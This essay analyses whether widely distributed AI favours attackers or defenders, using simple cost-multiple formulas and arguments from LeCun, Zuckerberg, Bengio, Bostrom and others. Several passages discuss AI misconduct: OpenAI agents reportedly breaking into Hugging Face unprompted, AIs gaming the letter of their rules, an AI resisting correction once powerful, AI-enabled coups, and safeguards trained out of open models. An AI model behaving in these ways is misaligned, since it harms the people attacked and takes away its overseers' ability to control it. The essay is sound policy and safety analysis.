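Of the three things that can favour an attacker, the scale of the harm matters most in biology, because a disease can spread by itself. The anthrax letters came as a complete surprise, and the response cost vastly more than the attack, but they didn't cause a catastrophe because the disease didn't pass from person to person. Doctors could give antibiotics to the people who might have been exposed, and the deaths stopped at five.

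Surprise matters less than contagion, though with a year's warning of the exact pathogen, defenders could have a vaccine ready, which might prevent the catastrophe altogether. Surprise is so damaging mainly because the outbreak keeps growing undetected. If each case led to fewer than one other on average, a month's delay in detection would still kill people but wouldn't put the whole world at risk.

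The cost multiple matters more before an outbreak, when a government has to pay for masks, clean air and surveillance against an attack that may never come. It matters least once an outbreak has begun. Rich countries spent enormous sums on Covid-19 in 2020, but spending more that December couldn't have made up for the time lost in the previous eleven months.

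## The argument that many good AIs would defeat a few bad ones

Even if defence takes more resources than attack, it can be feasible when defenders have far more resources than attackers. Yann LeCun and Mark Zuckerberg both expect defenders to have this advantage, because most people don't want to attack anyone, and conclude that powerful AI is safer when many people have it.

LeCun made an early version of the argument in a Facebook post that he labelled as not really serious. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, reprints the post. LeCun wrote that if someone built a malevolent general AI, people could build a specialised AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. He argued that, given equal computing power, the specialised AI should win because it could devote itself entirely to the fight, while its opponent would also have to work on taking over the world.

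By 2023 he was making the argument in earnest. Before a public debate that June, he told The Hub, a Canadian news site, that good people are "considerably more numerous and well-funded" than bad actors and would have more powerful AI. His example was social media, where AI already does much of the work of removing terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

Yann LeCun gave a fuller version of the argument in March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He expects many groups to improve AI gradually, rather than one group suddenly switching on a superintelligence and leaving everyone else behind. He thinks some of these groups will make AI controllable and safe, and that people will use the safe systems against any that go rogue. He also expects everyone to have an AI assistant that screens messages like a spam filter, so a hostile government's propaganda AI would have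 to get past an assistant at least as smart as itself.

Zuckerberg's version of the argument relies more on large institutions. In a 2024 letter quoted by TIME, he wrote that governments and companies with more computing power could check bad actors with less, as long as everyone had similar generations of models. In a 2026 essay for Meta, he argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today.

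Together, these versions rest on four premises:

- Most people are not attackers.
- Their AIs will do what they want.
- Their combined resources exceed the attackers' by enough to pay for defence.
- They can turn those resources to defence in time.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that people with good intentions outnumber those with bad ones. But the outcome depends more on how much AI each side has than on how many people it has. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". A single hostile state may have more computing power than thousands of criminals.

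### How large a majority the defenders need

Suppose attackers hold a share f of the world's AI resources, measured in computing power, and use all of it to attack. Everyone else holds the remaining 1 − f and spends a fraction g of that on defence. Defence holds if the defenders' spending, divided by the attackers', is at least the cost multiple:

g(1 − f) / f ≥ cost multiple

If f is 1 percent and g is 5 percent, the left side is 4.95, so defence succeeds up to a multiple of about 5. At a multiple of 10, everyone else would have to devote just over 10 percent of their resources to defence. At a multiple of 100, they would fail even if they used everything they had. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured f or g.

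| Attackers' share of AI (f) | Highest multiple defenders can afford at g = 5% | g needed at a multiple of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1% |
| 1% | 5 | 10% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 53% |
| 10% | 0.45 | More than they have |

Good people can outnumber bad people 99 to 1 and still lose, because they mostly want AI for things other than defence, such as their health, hobbies and businesses. Meta's auction is meant to direct extra computing power to whatever people collectively value most, and defending strangers may not rank high.

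Still, the argument is strong if defence is cheap. At the multiple of 0.9 calculated for Ukraine's interceptor drones, if attackers had 1 percent of the defenders' resources, the defenders would need to spend less than 1 percent of their own. But surprise and the risk of catastrophic harm can push the multiple far higher.

LeCun's 2016 joke points to an advantage for defenders that the formula leaves out. Attackers need some of their computing power for other things, such as hiding or making money. If they put only half of their computing power into the attack, defenders can withstand twice the multiple.

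Defenders may also have better models, as Zuckerberg expects in some cases. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's new open Glimmer models learned from Muse Spark, a larger proprietary model. An attacker who downloads Glimmer gets a weaker model than Meta has. If defenders get twice as much useful work from each unit of computing power, the multiple they can sustain doubles again, to about 20.

Stealing AI helps attackers. If they hijack 5 percent of everyone else's AI, their share of all AI rises from 1 percent to about 6 percent, and the multiple of the attackers' resources that defenders can devote to defence falls from 5 to 0.8.

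Zuckerberg concedes a more serious exception in Meta's essay. An AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt, and could then outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power. In the test, an AI with 1 percent of the world's computing power would count as 100 units against everyone else's 99. If the others devoted 5 percent of their units to defence, they could withstand a multiple of only 0.05, meaning 0.05 units of defence for each unit of attack.

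He suggests that several labs might reach this stage at about the same time and check one another. He also wants Meta and others to build enough computing power that they can keep up in self-improvement and still leave the large majority of it for people's own goals. If the new methods spread within months, as he says AI innovations usually do, everyone else becomes 100 times as efficient too and the original ratio returns. Until then, the other AIs could not stop the one that improved first.

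### When each defender guards only itself

The test counts all defensive resources as though attackers had to overcome all of them at once. Suppose 1,000 equal organisations share the other 99 percent of AI resources, and each uses 5 percent of its share to guard only itself. Attackers who direct everything at one organisation face a thousandth of the total defence, so the ratio of defensive to attacking resources falls from about 5 to 0.005.

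Zuckerberg's comparison with lawyers fails here, because in court both sides get time to prepare and a judge enforces the rules. A clinic under cyberattack has no judge. Even if it uses the same model as the attacker, it may have only the free version, while the attacker has paid for much more computing power to run it.

Shared defences largely solve this problem. LeCun's social media example works because a platform can check each post once for all its users. Zuckerberg makes a similar case for open-source software, where many people look for flaws and everyone can install the fix. If all 1,000 organisations use the same program, they can pool their spending to fix it. But a shared fix doesn't help an organisation that has left an old password exposed.

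Police and armies are another kind of shared defence. Perrigo objected that they have a monopoly on force. LeCun replied that American police have a legal monopoly even though many civilians own very powerful weapons. Perrigo asked whether that was going well, and LeCun said he considered guns a much bigger danger than AI to people in North America.

LeCun is right that police can keep order without being the only people with weapons, but they often arrive after a shooting has started. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who argued against LeCun in the 2023 debate, told The Hub that some mass shooters want to kill as many people as possible and would tell a superintelligent AI to do the same. A country can survive shootings because a person with a gun can kill only so many people before the police arrive, but an attack with AI might not have that limit.

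### Whether the defence comes in time

Defences that arrive after the harm don't help its victims. If only a fifth of the defenders' spending has taken effect when the attack does its damage, they can keep up only if defence costs no more than attack, rather than up to five times as much.

Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* that defenders could move much faster than they do now. He is replying to a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, and he thinks today's slow governments are a poor guide to that world. If the strongest AI could turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest could surely fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. More speculatively, he imagines tiny air filters inside the body and an automatic process that turns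 the discovery of a pathogen into instructions for adjusting a person's immune system.

He is probably right that the factories could produce the filters. But someone has to decide to install them before the attack, and the owners of millions of buildings have to agree. The defence also works only if the second-strongest AI isn't too far behind the strongest. Filters protect only against airborne threats, and an AI with that many factories could build other weapons.

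LeCun expects good AIs to stay close behind because breakthroughs spread fast. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that within three months others had reproduced AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. A three-month gap is manageable if progress is steady. At the rate of progress the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, a model three months behind could complete cyber tasks about 64 percent as long as those the leading model could complete.

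But three months is a long time during an attack. An outbreak that doubles every five days would grow about 260,000-fold in that time if nothing slowed it. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", though he means a lead over competitors. LeCun's argument works much better for an election campaign, where people can adjust their filters as new kinds of propaganda appear, than for an attack that does all its harm in a week.

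### Whether good people's AIs will be good

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argued alongside Tegmark in the 2023 debate, disputes the second premise. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he writes that an owner's goodwill may not be enough to make an AI behave well.

Part of his reasoning is that people can't list everything an AI shouldn't do. They give it a goal and an approximate description of what is unacceptable, probably in ordinary language. This works if the AI can easily reach the goal within those rules. If it can't, it is likely to find a way that complies with the wording of the rules but not their intent, as teams of lawyers do for companies. Stopping a capable attacker is difficult, so defensive AIs may be especially likely to look for loopholes.

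The break-in at Hugging Face is a real example of this problem. OpenAI's agents attacked without being told to, so under the resource test they moved from the defenders' share of AI to the attackers', even though no owner wanted to attack anyone.

A few such failures wouldn't change the balance much, but many AIs could fail together. If one company's model accounts for 30 percent of the world's AI and all its copies attack people at the same time, the attackers' share rises to at least 30 percent. If 5 percent of the remaining AI is used for defence, the defenders have at most 0.12 times as much AI as the attackers.

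In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg proposes having several leading labs whose models have different values and can check each other. That would help if the models also had different weaknesses, but models trained on similar data with similar methods may have the same ones.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Munk AI debate* that there may be no powerful good AIs. If nobody learns how to make a powerful AI reliably pursue what people want, good people, however rich and numerous, will have no good AIs to use against the bad ones.

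LeCun partly agreed. He told The Hub in 2023 that language models like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe", and bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years. He had a design for such a system, but he hadn't built it and said he didn't know whether it would work. The system would choose actions to satisfy an objective, which could include guardrails such as obeying people. Byrnes replied in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the design could produce controllable AI only if someone solved a hard problem in its "intrinsic cost" module, the built-in part that determines what the AI tries to avoid.

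On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun compared making AI safe to making jet engines safe. Engineers had no general proof of safety, but they refined the engines over decades until they became extremely reliable. He expects AI developers to correct faulty guardrails in the same way. The comparison is persuasive for faults that appear early and do limited damage, but less reassuring about an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction.

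Zuckerberg expects agents to become aligned largely through market pressure. He argues that people won't trust an agent with their private lives if it acts against them, so by the time billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". Everyday use would expose an agent that spends its owner's money badly, but it is weak evidence of what the agent would do in a situation that has never arisen, such as a chance to take control of its own servers.

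Even complete success in making AIs obey their users would help attackers as well as defenders. Zuckerberg wants agents to have legal and safety boundaries that would make them refuse some requests, but the user of an open-weight model can train those boundaries away. Bengio adds that an open model's safeguards are easier to get around, and that the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

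### The attacker's choice of method

Bengio also doubts that a majority of good AIs would win even if they behaved perfectly, because a few rogue AIs could choose whichever method gives attackers the greatest advantage. His main example is a biological weapon, which rogue AIs could develop quietly and release all at once.

The cost multiple in the test therefore can't be an average over all kinds of attack. Suppose attackers have three methods, with multiples of 0.5, 2 and 50, and defenders can afford a total multiple of 5. If each method needs its own defence, defenders can cover the first two at a combined multiple of 2.5, but attackers will then use the third. The number of methods alone can also exceed what defenders can afford, because ten methods with a multiple of 2 each would require a combined multiple of 20.

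LeCun replies that even countries avoid biological weapons for fear of harming their own people. Bengio agrees, but points out that this fear wouldn't restrain an AI intent on eliminating humanity. LeCun also said in 2024 that language models gave attackers no more help than a search engine. Active Site's laboratory trial of mid-2025 models fits that claim fairly well for beginners, but AI has improved a great deal since.

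Defenders can also make the worst methods more expensive. Zuckerberg proposes limiting the production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling the spread of knowledge. If such limits made the third method ten times as expensive for attackers without changing the cost of defence, its multiple would fall from 50 to 5. The three methods together would then require a multiple of 7.5, which is still too high at g = 5 percent but affordable at about 8 percent. The plan is sensible, but much of the protection would come from regulating materials, which a government could do whether or not everyone had powerful AI.

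### Defenders who obey the law

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, thinks that even if people built good artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs with general abilities that match people's, the good AGIs might still lose to out-of-control ones. This is partly because people wouldn't trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and partly because responsible owners would be reluctant to use them aggressively.

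The law would also restrain good AIs. Suppose a bank's AI traces an attack to a foreign hospital's server that criminals have hijacked. Shutting the server down might stop the attack, but it could also endanger patients and break the law, so the AI has to ask the bank's lawyers, who contact the police. By the time anyone approves the shutdown, the criminals' AI may have moved to another server. If legal restrictions mean that defenders need three times the resources for the same protection, a cost multiple of 4 becomes 12.

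However, most defence takes place on the defender's own property. A company can repair its software, and a school can filter its air, without anyone else's permission. The law also gives defenders powers that attackers lack. Police can get a warrant, banks can freeze accounts, and cloud companies can cut off customers, while attackers have to hide from all of them. Governments could approve some quick, reversible actions in advance, so that a defensive AI doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each one.

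These replies don't help much if the only effective defence is to stop someone else's AI before it acts. That could mean inspecting private data centres and shutting down systems that haven't yet harmed anyone. Byrnes considers more drastic measures, including using force to stop anyone from building such AI and putting a friendly AI that people can't correct in charge of defence. He thinks governments and developers are unlikely to adopt these measures, and that mistakes in carrying them out could be disastrous. An uncorrectable AI in charge of everyone's defence would also be the single superintelligence that Zuckerberg wants to avoid.

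### Deterrence among many AI holders

Rivals can stay at peace even if neither can afford to defend itself. States with nuclear weapons can't reliably stop each other's missiles, but each expects the other to retaliate. States or companies with powerful AI might restrain each other in the same way. Suppose an attack would certainly gain the attacker $100 billion, and retaliation would cost the attacker $1 trillion. The attacker would lose money on average if the chance of retaliation were above 10 percent. This would be true even if defence cost 100 times as much as attack.

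Deterrence works only if the victim can still retaliate. Bengio writes that people and countries keep their bargains when neither side is sure enough of defeating the other, and that superintelligence may not preserve that balance. On a Lawfare podcast, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave the example of an AI that designs a good anti-missile system. The system's owner could attack first and stop most of the missiles fired in return, so a better defence would make war more likely.

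This is one of the better arguments for spreading powerful AI among rivals. If they all acquired the anti-missile system at about the same time, none could attack without fear of punishment. But the argument only supports spreading AI among a few states that can identify and punish each other, not giving it to everyone.

When a state with two rivals is attacked, it has two obvious suspects. If millions of people could have carried out the attack, the victim may never learn whom to punish. When more people or groups are able to attack, it is also more likely that at least one of them doesn't fear punishment. Suppose each has a one in 1,000 chance each year of being undeterred. With ten of them, the chance that at least one is undeterred is about 1 percent. With 10,000, at least one almost certainly is.

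Good AIs could help find the culprits, and Zuckerberg wants labs to work with the police to identify people who misuse their systems. He also wants agents to have a fully private mode in which even Meta can't see what people are doing. It would be hard to do both well, because Meta couldn't report someone who was using its AI in private mode to plan an attack. Investigators could still look for traces on the victim's network.

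Even perfect identification wouldn't deter attackers with nothing to lose, so defenders would still need a way to stop them or limit the harm.

### When the argument goes through

The argument is strongest for attacks like spam, ordinary fraud and the search for flaws in widely used software. The attackers hold a small share of AI, the AIs involved have mostly done as their owners wished, and one filter or repair can protect everyone who uses it. Defenders can usually recover from the attacks that get through and improve their defences before the next ones. An affordable multiple of about 5 may well be enough against such attacks.

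It can also succeed when the cost multiple is much higher, if the possible attackers are few, identifiable and afraid of retaliation. Great powers may meet these conditions, but an anonymous user of an open-weight model often won't.

Defenders would have to prepare for a contagious pathogen before the attack. Filters and sensors already in place might bring the multiple down to one they could afford. Good AIs would be much less useful if they started work after the release, even if they greatly outnumbered the bad ones.

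Zuckerberg has acknowledged that the argument may stop working. In 2024 he said on a podcast that it may not be safe to open-source AI if its capabilities change significantly, according to Fortune (2025). On biological and chemical risks, he wrote in his essay for Meta that the strategy should change "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Waiting for examples is reasonable if the first one is small enough to learn from and developers can still withdraw the capability. Developers can't withdraw open-weight models that attackers already have, though they can stop releasing new versions.

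## Whether an attacker's advantage is a reason to centralise AI

If well-meaning people's AIs can't always stop a few attackers, it may be safer to let only a few people or institutions hold powerful AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related case about dangerous technologies in general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could have banned physics research or confiscated glass, but the method would have got out and some glass would have remained. Some of the many people able to destroy a city would then have done it.

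Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today no state can reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them badly.

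The more harm an attack does, the less easy it has to be to threaten civilisation. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb with a year's work. If the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions in that time, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

Nick Bostrom argues only that nobody should be confident his vulnerable world hypothesis is false, not that it is true. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

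### How the number of holders affects the risk

Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 essay, gives a formula for the risk from AI if society and regulation stay as they are:

risk = PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

- PA is the chance that, within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- PB is the chance that someone then deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic.
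- PC is the chance that someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- PD is the chance that existing defences protect us anyway.

The offence-defence balance affects the risk through PD, the probability that defences work. If defences always worked, PD would be 1 and the risk would be zero, however many people had the AI. The easier it is to attack, the more the outcome depends on whether anyone tries. If PB is 60 percent and the other three are 50 percent, the risk is 20 percent.

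Bengio remarks that cutting the number of parties with access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. If each party independently has a one-in-a-million chance each year of attempting a catastrophe, the annual chance of at least one attempt is 63 percent with a million parties and 0.1 percent with a thousand. If PB and PC both shrink in this way, the risk in the example falls from 20 percent to 0.04 percent.

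Limiting the number of holders only works if each one is very unlikely to attempt an attack. If the chance per holder is one in 1,000, at least one attempt is practically certain with a million holders, and there is still a 63 percent chance of one with a thousand.

Small restrictions may also achieve very little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from easily available weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows even roughly how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the apocalyptic residual is 100,000 people, and the number needed is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 100,000. Halving the residual would then prevent the devastation about 6 percent of the time, and cutting it a thousandfold would do so about 60 percent of the time.

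### Who the few would be

The calculation assumes that the thousand holders are a random sample of the million, but someone would choose them, and careful selection could make them safer. Bengio wants highly ethical and rigorously trained people to handle the most powerful systems, with a committee making the important decisions. If one person in 1,000 would agree to a catastrophic order, requiring two independently chosen people to agree reduces the chance of approval to one in a million.

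On the other hand, people who seek control of the most powerful AI may want power more than most people do, and have more to gain from misusing it. Bostrom points out that if only a handful of actors could launch a nuclear first strike, a one-in-a-million chance that each would do so isn't very alarming. The situation is much more worrying if ordinary motives, such as the fear that a rival will strike first, push them towards a strike. A thousand holders would be as dangerous as the million if each had a one in 1,000 chance of making an attempt each year, and so would ten holders if each had a chance of about one in ten.

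If fewer people held the AI, each of them would also have more power. Suppose an attempt succeeds one time in 1,000 if a million people hold the AI, but half the time if only a thousand do, because each has far more computing power and faces fewer capable defenders. Going from a million holders to a thousand would then reduce expected attempts a thousandfold, from one a year to 0.001, but would only halve expected successful attacks, from 0.001 a year to 0.0005.

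There may also be more holders than officially counted. Bostrom notes that during the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters had all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. If 1,000 organisations each have 1,000 employees who could misuse the AI on their own, there are again a million holders.

The people in charge may be the greatest danger. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. An AI workforce could instead be loyal to a single leader, or have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI that surpasses top experts in weapons development, strategy or cyberattacks. Wider access to AI would end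 that exclusivity, but it wouldn't remove secret loyalties.

### Theft and failure at the centre

One project is probably easier to guard than five. If thieves have a 5 percent chance a year of stealing the model from any one project, they have about a 23 percent chance of stealing it from at least one of five. But a single project would be a more valuable target, and if thieves' extra effort raised their chance of success to 23 percent, centralising would not have reduced the risk of theft. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers the overall effect on security unclear, because a single project would have more resources for protection but might provoke larger and earlier attacks.

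Rivals might also try to stop a project they can't steal from. Forethought gives the example of China blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, to slow a centralised US project. The essay tentatively concludes that a single project would be bad overall because it would concentrate power.

The centre's own AI could also be the attacker. Having fewer holders makes it less likely that one of them gives a bad instruction, but it doesn't remove a flaw in the model they all use. In the example with Bengio's formula, suppose PC comes entirely from such a flaw, so it stays at 50 percent when access shrinks a thousandfold. The risk then falls only from 20 to 12.5 percent. If the restriction also leaves no other capable AI to help with defence, so that PD drops to zero, the risk is 25 percent, higher than before the restriction.

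Bengio proposes restricting only superhuman AIs that nobody has shown to be safe. He agrees that a large and diverse set of safe AIs would help against a rogue one. His main worry is that an algorithmic improvement might suddenly make one system far more intelligent than all the others. Restricting access to that system would weaken defence only slightly at first, because no other AI could match it. But its handlers would have "something like dynamite in their hands", and nobody outside could check them.

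### What the centre could do to everyone else

An advantage for attackers also helps whoever controls the centre. Suppose defenders need 10 times the AI resources an attacker uses, and the centre holds a tenth of the world's AI resources. Everyone else could use all of their AI resources for defence and still fall short. If defenders needed only half as much as the attacker, about 6 percent of those resources would be enough. So the same advantage that makes it dangerous to give criminals powerful AI would also make the centre very hard to resist. Others might not be able to deter the centre either, because they may have no way to retaliate if it has the only powerful AI.

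The centre could also coerce others without attacking anyone. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman showed that states at the hubs of global economic networks can use their position to do this. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that frontier AI now fits this pattern, and that the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services behind them. If a country relies on foreign AI to find flaws in its hospitals' software, a threat to cut off access could be almost as frightening as a threat to attack the hospitals.

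### Whether anyone could enforce it

Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, worries that a very large number of people may be able to build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. This is more likely if safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, if progress depends more on software than on computing power, and if organisations can't keep their software secret for long. Bergal thinks AGI is much more likely to end in an existential disaster if more than a few well-resourced actors can build it. This supports limiting AGI to a few actors, but the same conditions would make that very hard to do.

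Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Suppose 1,000 holders keep a dangerous capability to themselves for six months, after which a million people have it. If each holder has a one-in-a-million chance per year of attempting an attack, the chance of at least one attempt is 0.05 percent during those six months and 63 percent in the following year. The restriction delays the larger risk by six months, which helps only if someone uses the time to prepare.

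Once anyone can run the AI, a government that wants to prevent misuse has to watch the users. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene if they see signs of a dangerous act. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. He warns that the surveillance could also help despots prevent rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to show that there was a better way. He leaves open whether the protection would be worth these dangers.

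Governments can control chips more easily than model files that people have already downloaded, so they can limit who trains the next frontier model as long as training one takes enormous computing power. Bengio adds that secret projects would probably have less money and fewer top scientists. But Bergal observed in 2020 that smaller teams were close behind the leaders and could reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources, so limits on chips may only delay those teams.

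### Why a larger advantage for attackers can be better for states

Easier attack doesn't always make states worse off. In the two-state model by Bressler and colleagues, welfare first falls as attack gets easier and then rises again, in a U-shape. The attacker's chance of winning a war is

m × A / (m × A + D)

where A and D are the two sides' arms. The number m is how many times the attacker's arms the defender needs for an even chance. At m = 1/3 the attacker needs three times as much as the defender, and at m = 3 the defender needs three times as much as the attacker.

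When m is very low, a few arms are enough to keep the peace. As m rises, each state has to arm more heavily to deter the other, which leaves less money for everything else. Eventually neither can afford enough arms to deter an attack, and they go to war.

Once war is unavoidable and m is above 1, a further rise in m makes the war less costly because states spend less on arms. They gain less from extra arms because it matters more who attacks than who has the larger army. At m = 1, an attacker that starts with equal forces and then arms 10 percent more raises its chance of winning from 50 to 52.4 percent. At m = 10, the same increase raises it only from 90.9 to 91.7 percent.

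Wars also get shorter as m rises. Each military operation in the model ends in a stalemate with probability 1/(m + 1), and the war continues until one side wins decisively. The average war lasts two operations at m = 1 and 1.1 at m = 10.

The winner then rules both territories and needs no more arms. Bressler and colleagues give the example of Japan, where warlords fought each other for over a hundred years. Siege cannons and large permanent armies eventually made conquest easier, three rulers unified the country, and a long peace followed.

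Little of this applies to terrorists, criminals or rogue AIs. When attacking is easier, defenders still have to spend more, as they do in the model before war breaks out. But welfare recovers in the model largely because one side wins and the threat disappears. After one gang extorts money from a hospital, another can attack the next day, so a defender facing thousands of possible attackers can never stop paying for defence.

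The result also doesn't fit catastrophic harm. In the model, a quick war does less damage than a long one, but a pathogen can kill more people because it spreads too fast for anyone to respond. Bressler and colleagues also show that the U-shape disappears if even a state that was certain to win would lose more from war than it gained, because neither state would then attack. They call this the Pyrrhic Victory condition and suggest that nuclear weapons may have created it for much of the world. If so, AI that favoured attack might not lead to war between nuclear powers, unless it also gave one of them a good missile defence.

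The model isn't an argument for putting one body in charge of the world's AI either. Bressler and colleagues say it doesn't imply that uniting the whole world would improve welfare, partly because oceans and mountains favour defence. That reason is weaker for cyberattacks, which cross oceans easily. But Bressler and colleagues also warn that concentrating power further could entrench a bad regime, and they consider voluntary federation better than conquest.

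### Proposals without a single controller

Bengio's *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* recommends several non-profit laboratories, independent of governments, that would work together to defend democracy and counter rogue AIs. He presents this as a "plan B" in case regulation fails. Having several laboratories would avoid a single point of failure and limit the concentration of power. The laboratories would answer to international, democratic institutions. In his 2023 FAQ, he had already suggested that neutral international organisations should hold the most dangerous systems and keep their code and parameters secret.

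Whether several laboratories are safer than one depends on what each could do alone. Suppose each of five laboratories independently has a 5 percent chance a year of falling under the control of someone who would abuse its AI. The chance of this happening in a given year is about 23 percent for at least one laboratory, but only 0.12 percent for three or more. Requiring three laboratories to approve every dangerous use would therefore prevent most abuse. It wouldn't prevent theft unless each laboratory held only part of the model, because a thief needs only one complete copy. Even laboratories that worked only on defence would have dangerous tools to steal, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, research on defensive AI can also speed up attack.

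Special hardware could enforce such an agreement between states. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would block a large training run until several states had approved it. Such chips could also let one state run another's model privately. The developer couldn't withdraw access later, which would weaken the threat of a cut-off. A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), also discusses capping AI capabilities or moving all frontier development into a shared international project. It acknowledges that even equal general-purpose AI wouldn't prevent every dangerous shift in the balance of power.

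Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that, if the first AGI project might end up as a world government, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to run it under a temporary agreement with fixed voting shares. Countries outside the coalition would get major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. *An international project to develop AGI*, also from Forethought, tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option, but lists bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power as risks.

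Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, want many AIs that keep each other in check. They argue that if people can control the first superintelligence well enough to give it the right goal, that control would also let them stop it from taking over. Many parties could then deploy copies for different purposes. They think civilisation already works this way, because it has no single goal and people mostly cooperate when they expect to benefit. This is a good objection to building one benevolent AI ruler. But keeping many superintelligences in check indefinitely may be harder than controlling the first one, and copies of the same system could all fail together.

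Their plan depends on secure computers. They say most of the necessary techniques have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but the software industry has built too much on insecure foundations to start again. They suggest replacing the old systems gradually, much as cities require owners to reinforce buildings against earthquakes when they renovate. This would make cyber defence cheaper for everyone without restricting AI. However, they expect that even after a major attack, people would spend more on familiar methods that don't work.

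They are less able to avoid central power for biological weapons. They accept that preventing such attacks would take monitoring about as extensive as a surveillance state's. They would leave it to a network of automated monitors that watch each other and reveal information to people only if an agreed warning sign appears. They also propose a related system to defend against weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. It would use force against violators and have an effective monopoly on force, though no single person or state would be in charge.

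All sides would have to switch that defence on at the same time, because whoever was ready first might attack instead. Fear of this could start a war that nobody wanted. Peterson and colleagues "see no simple answer" to the problem.

### Which threats each arrangement reduces

| Threat | One controller | A few holders who check each other | Many holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by individuals and gangs | Lowest, while the restriction lasts | Low, while the restriction lasts | Highest |
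| Seizure of power by those in charge | Highest | Lower, if none can act alone | Lowest, unless one holder can overpower the rest |
| Theft of the best AI | One target, but the most valuable | Several targets, and one theft is enough | Little reason to steal it |
| A dangerous flaw in the AI | No comparable AI to resist it | Others can resist if their AIs differ | Others can resist if their AIs differ, but more people can make mistakes |
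| War between rival states | Outsiders may attack the project | Lower, if they can enforce an agreement | Harder to deter, because there are more suspects |

Misuse by individuals is probably the most important risk when the weapon is a contagious pathogen, since one successful attack could kill millions. Losses from ordinary fraud are recoverable, so preventing them wouldn't justify the risk of a coup that comes with centralising AI.

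Even for pathogens, governments may be able to restrict something much narrower than AI. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA for everyone, so that people couldn't buy their own synthesis machines. Controlling those companies wouldn't enable anyone to overthrow a government. Governments have nothing similar to restrict for cyberattacks, because an attacker needs little more than the AI and a computer. They would have to restrict the AI itself, and the restriction would stop working once an open-weight model could carry out the same attacks.

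## Giving defenders the stronger tools first

Developers can give defenders powerful AI first and let it spread more widely later. This is a middle course between keeping it in a few hands permanently and giving it to everyone at once. It works only if the leading developers stay ahead of attackers and defenders use the extra time well.

### Why the largest developers stay ahead

Training an AI to a given standard gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost of training about every six and a half months. At that rate, a model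 that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million after a little over three and a half years.

Falling costs give more people access to any given capability, but they also give everyone a better model for the same money. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on training and a criminal gang can spend $1 million. When a dangerous capability first costs $100 million, only the company can train a model that has it. Three and a half years later the gang can train one for $1 million, but by then the company's $100 million buys a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. The company therefore gets each dangerous capability first and always has a stronger model to defend against it.

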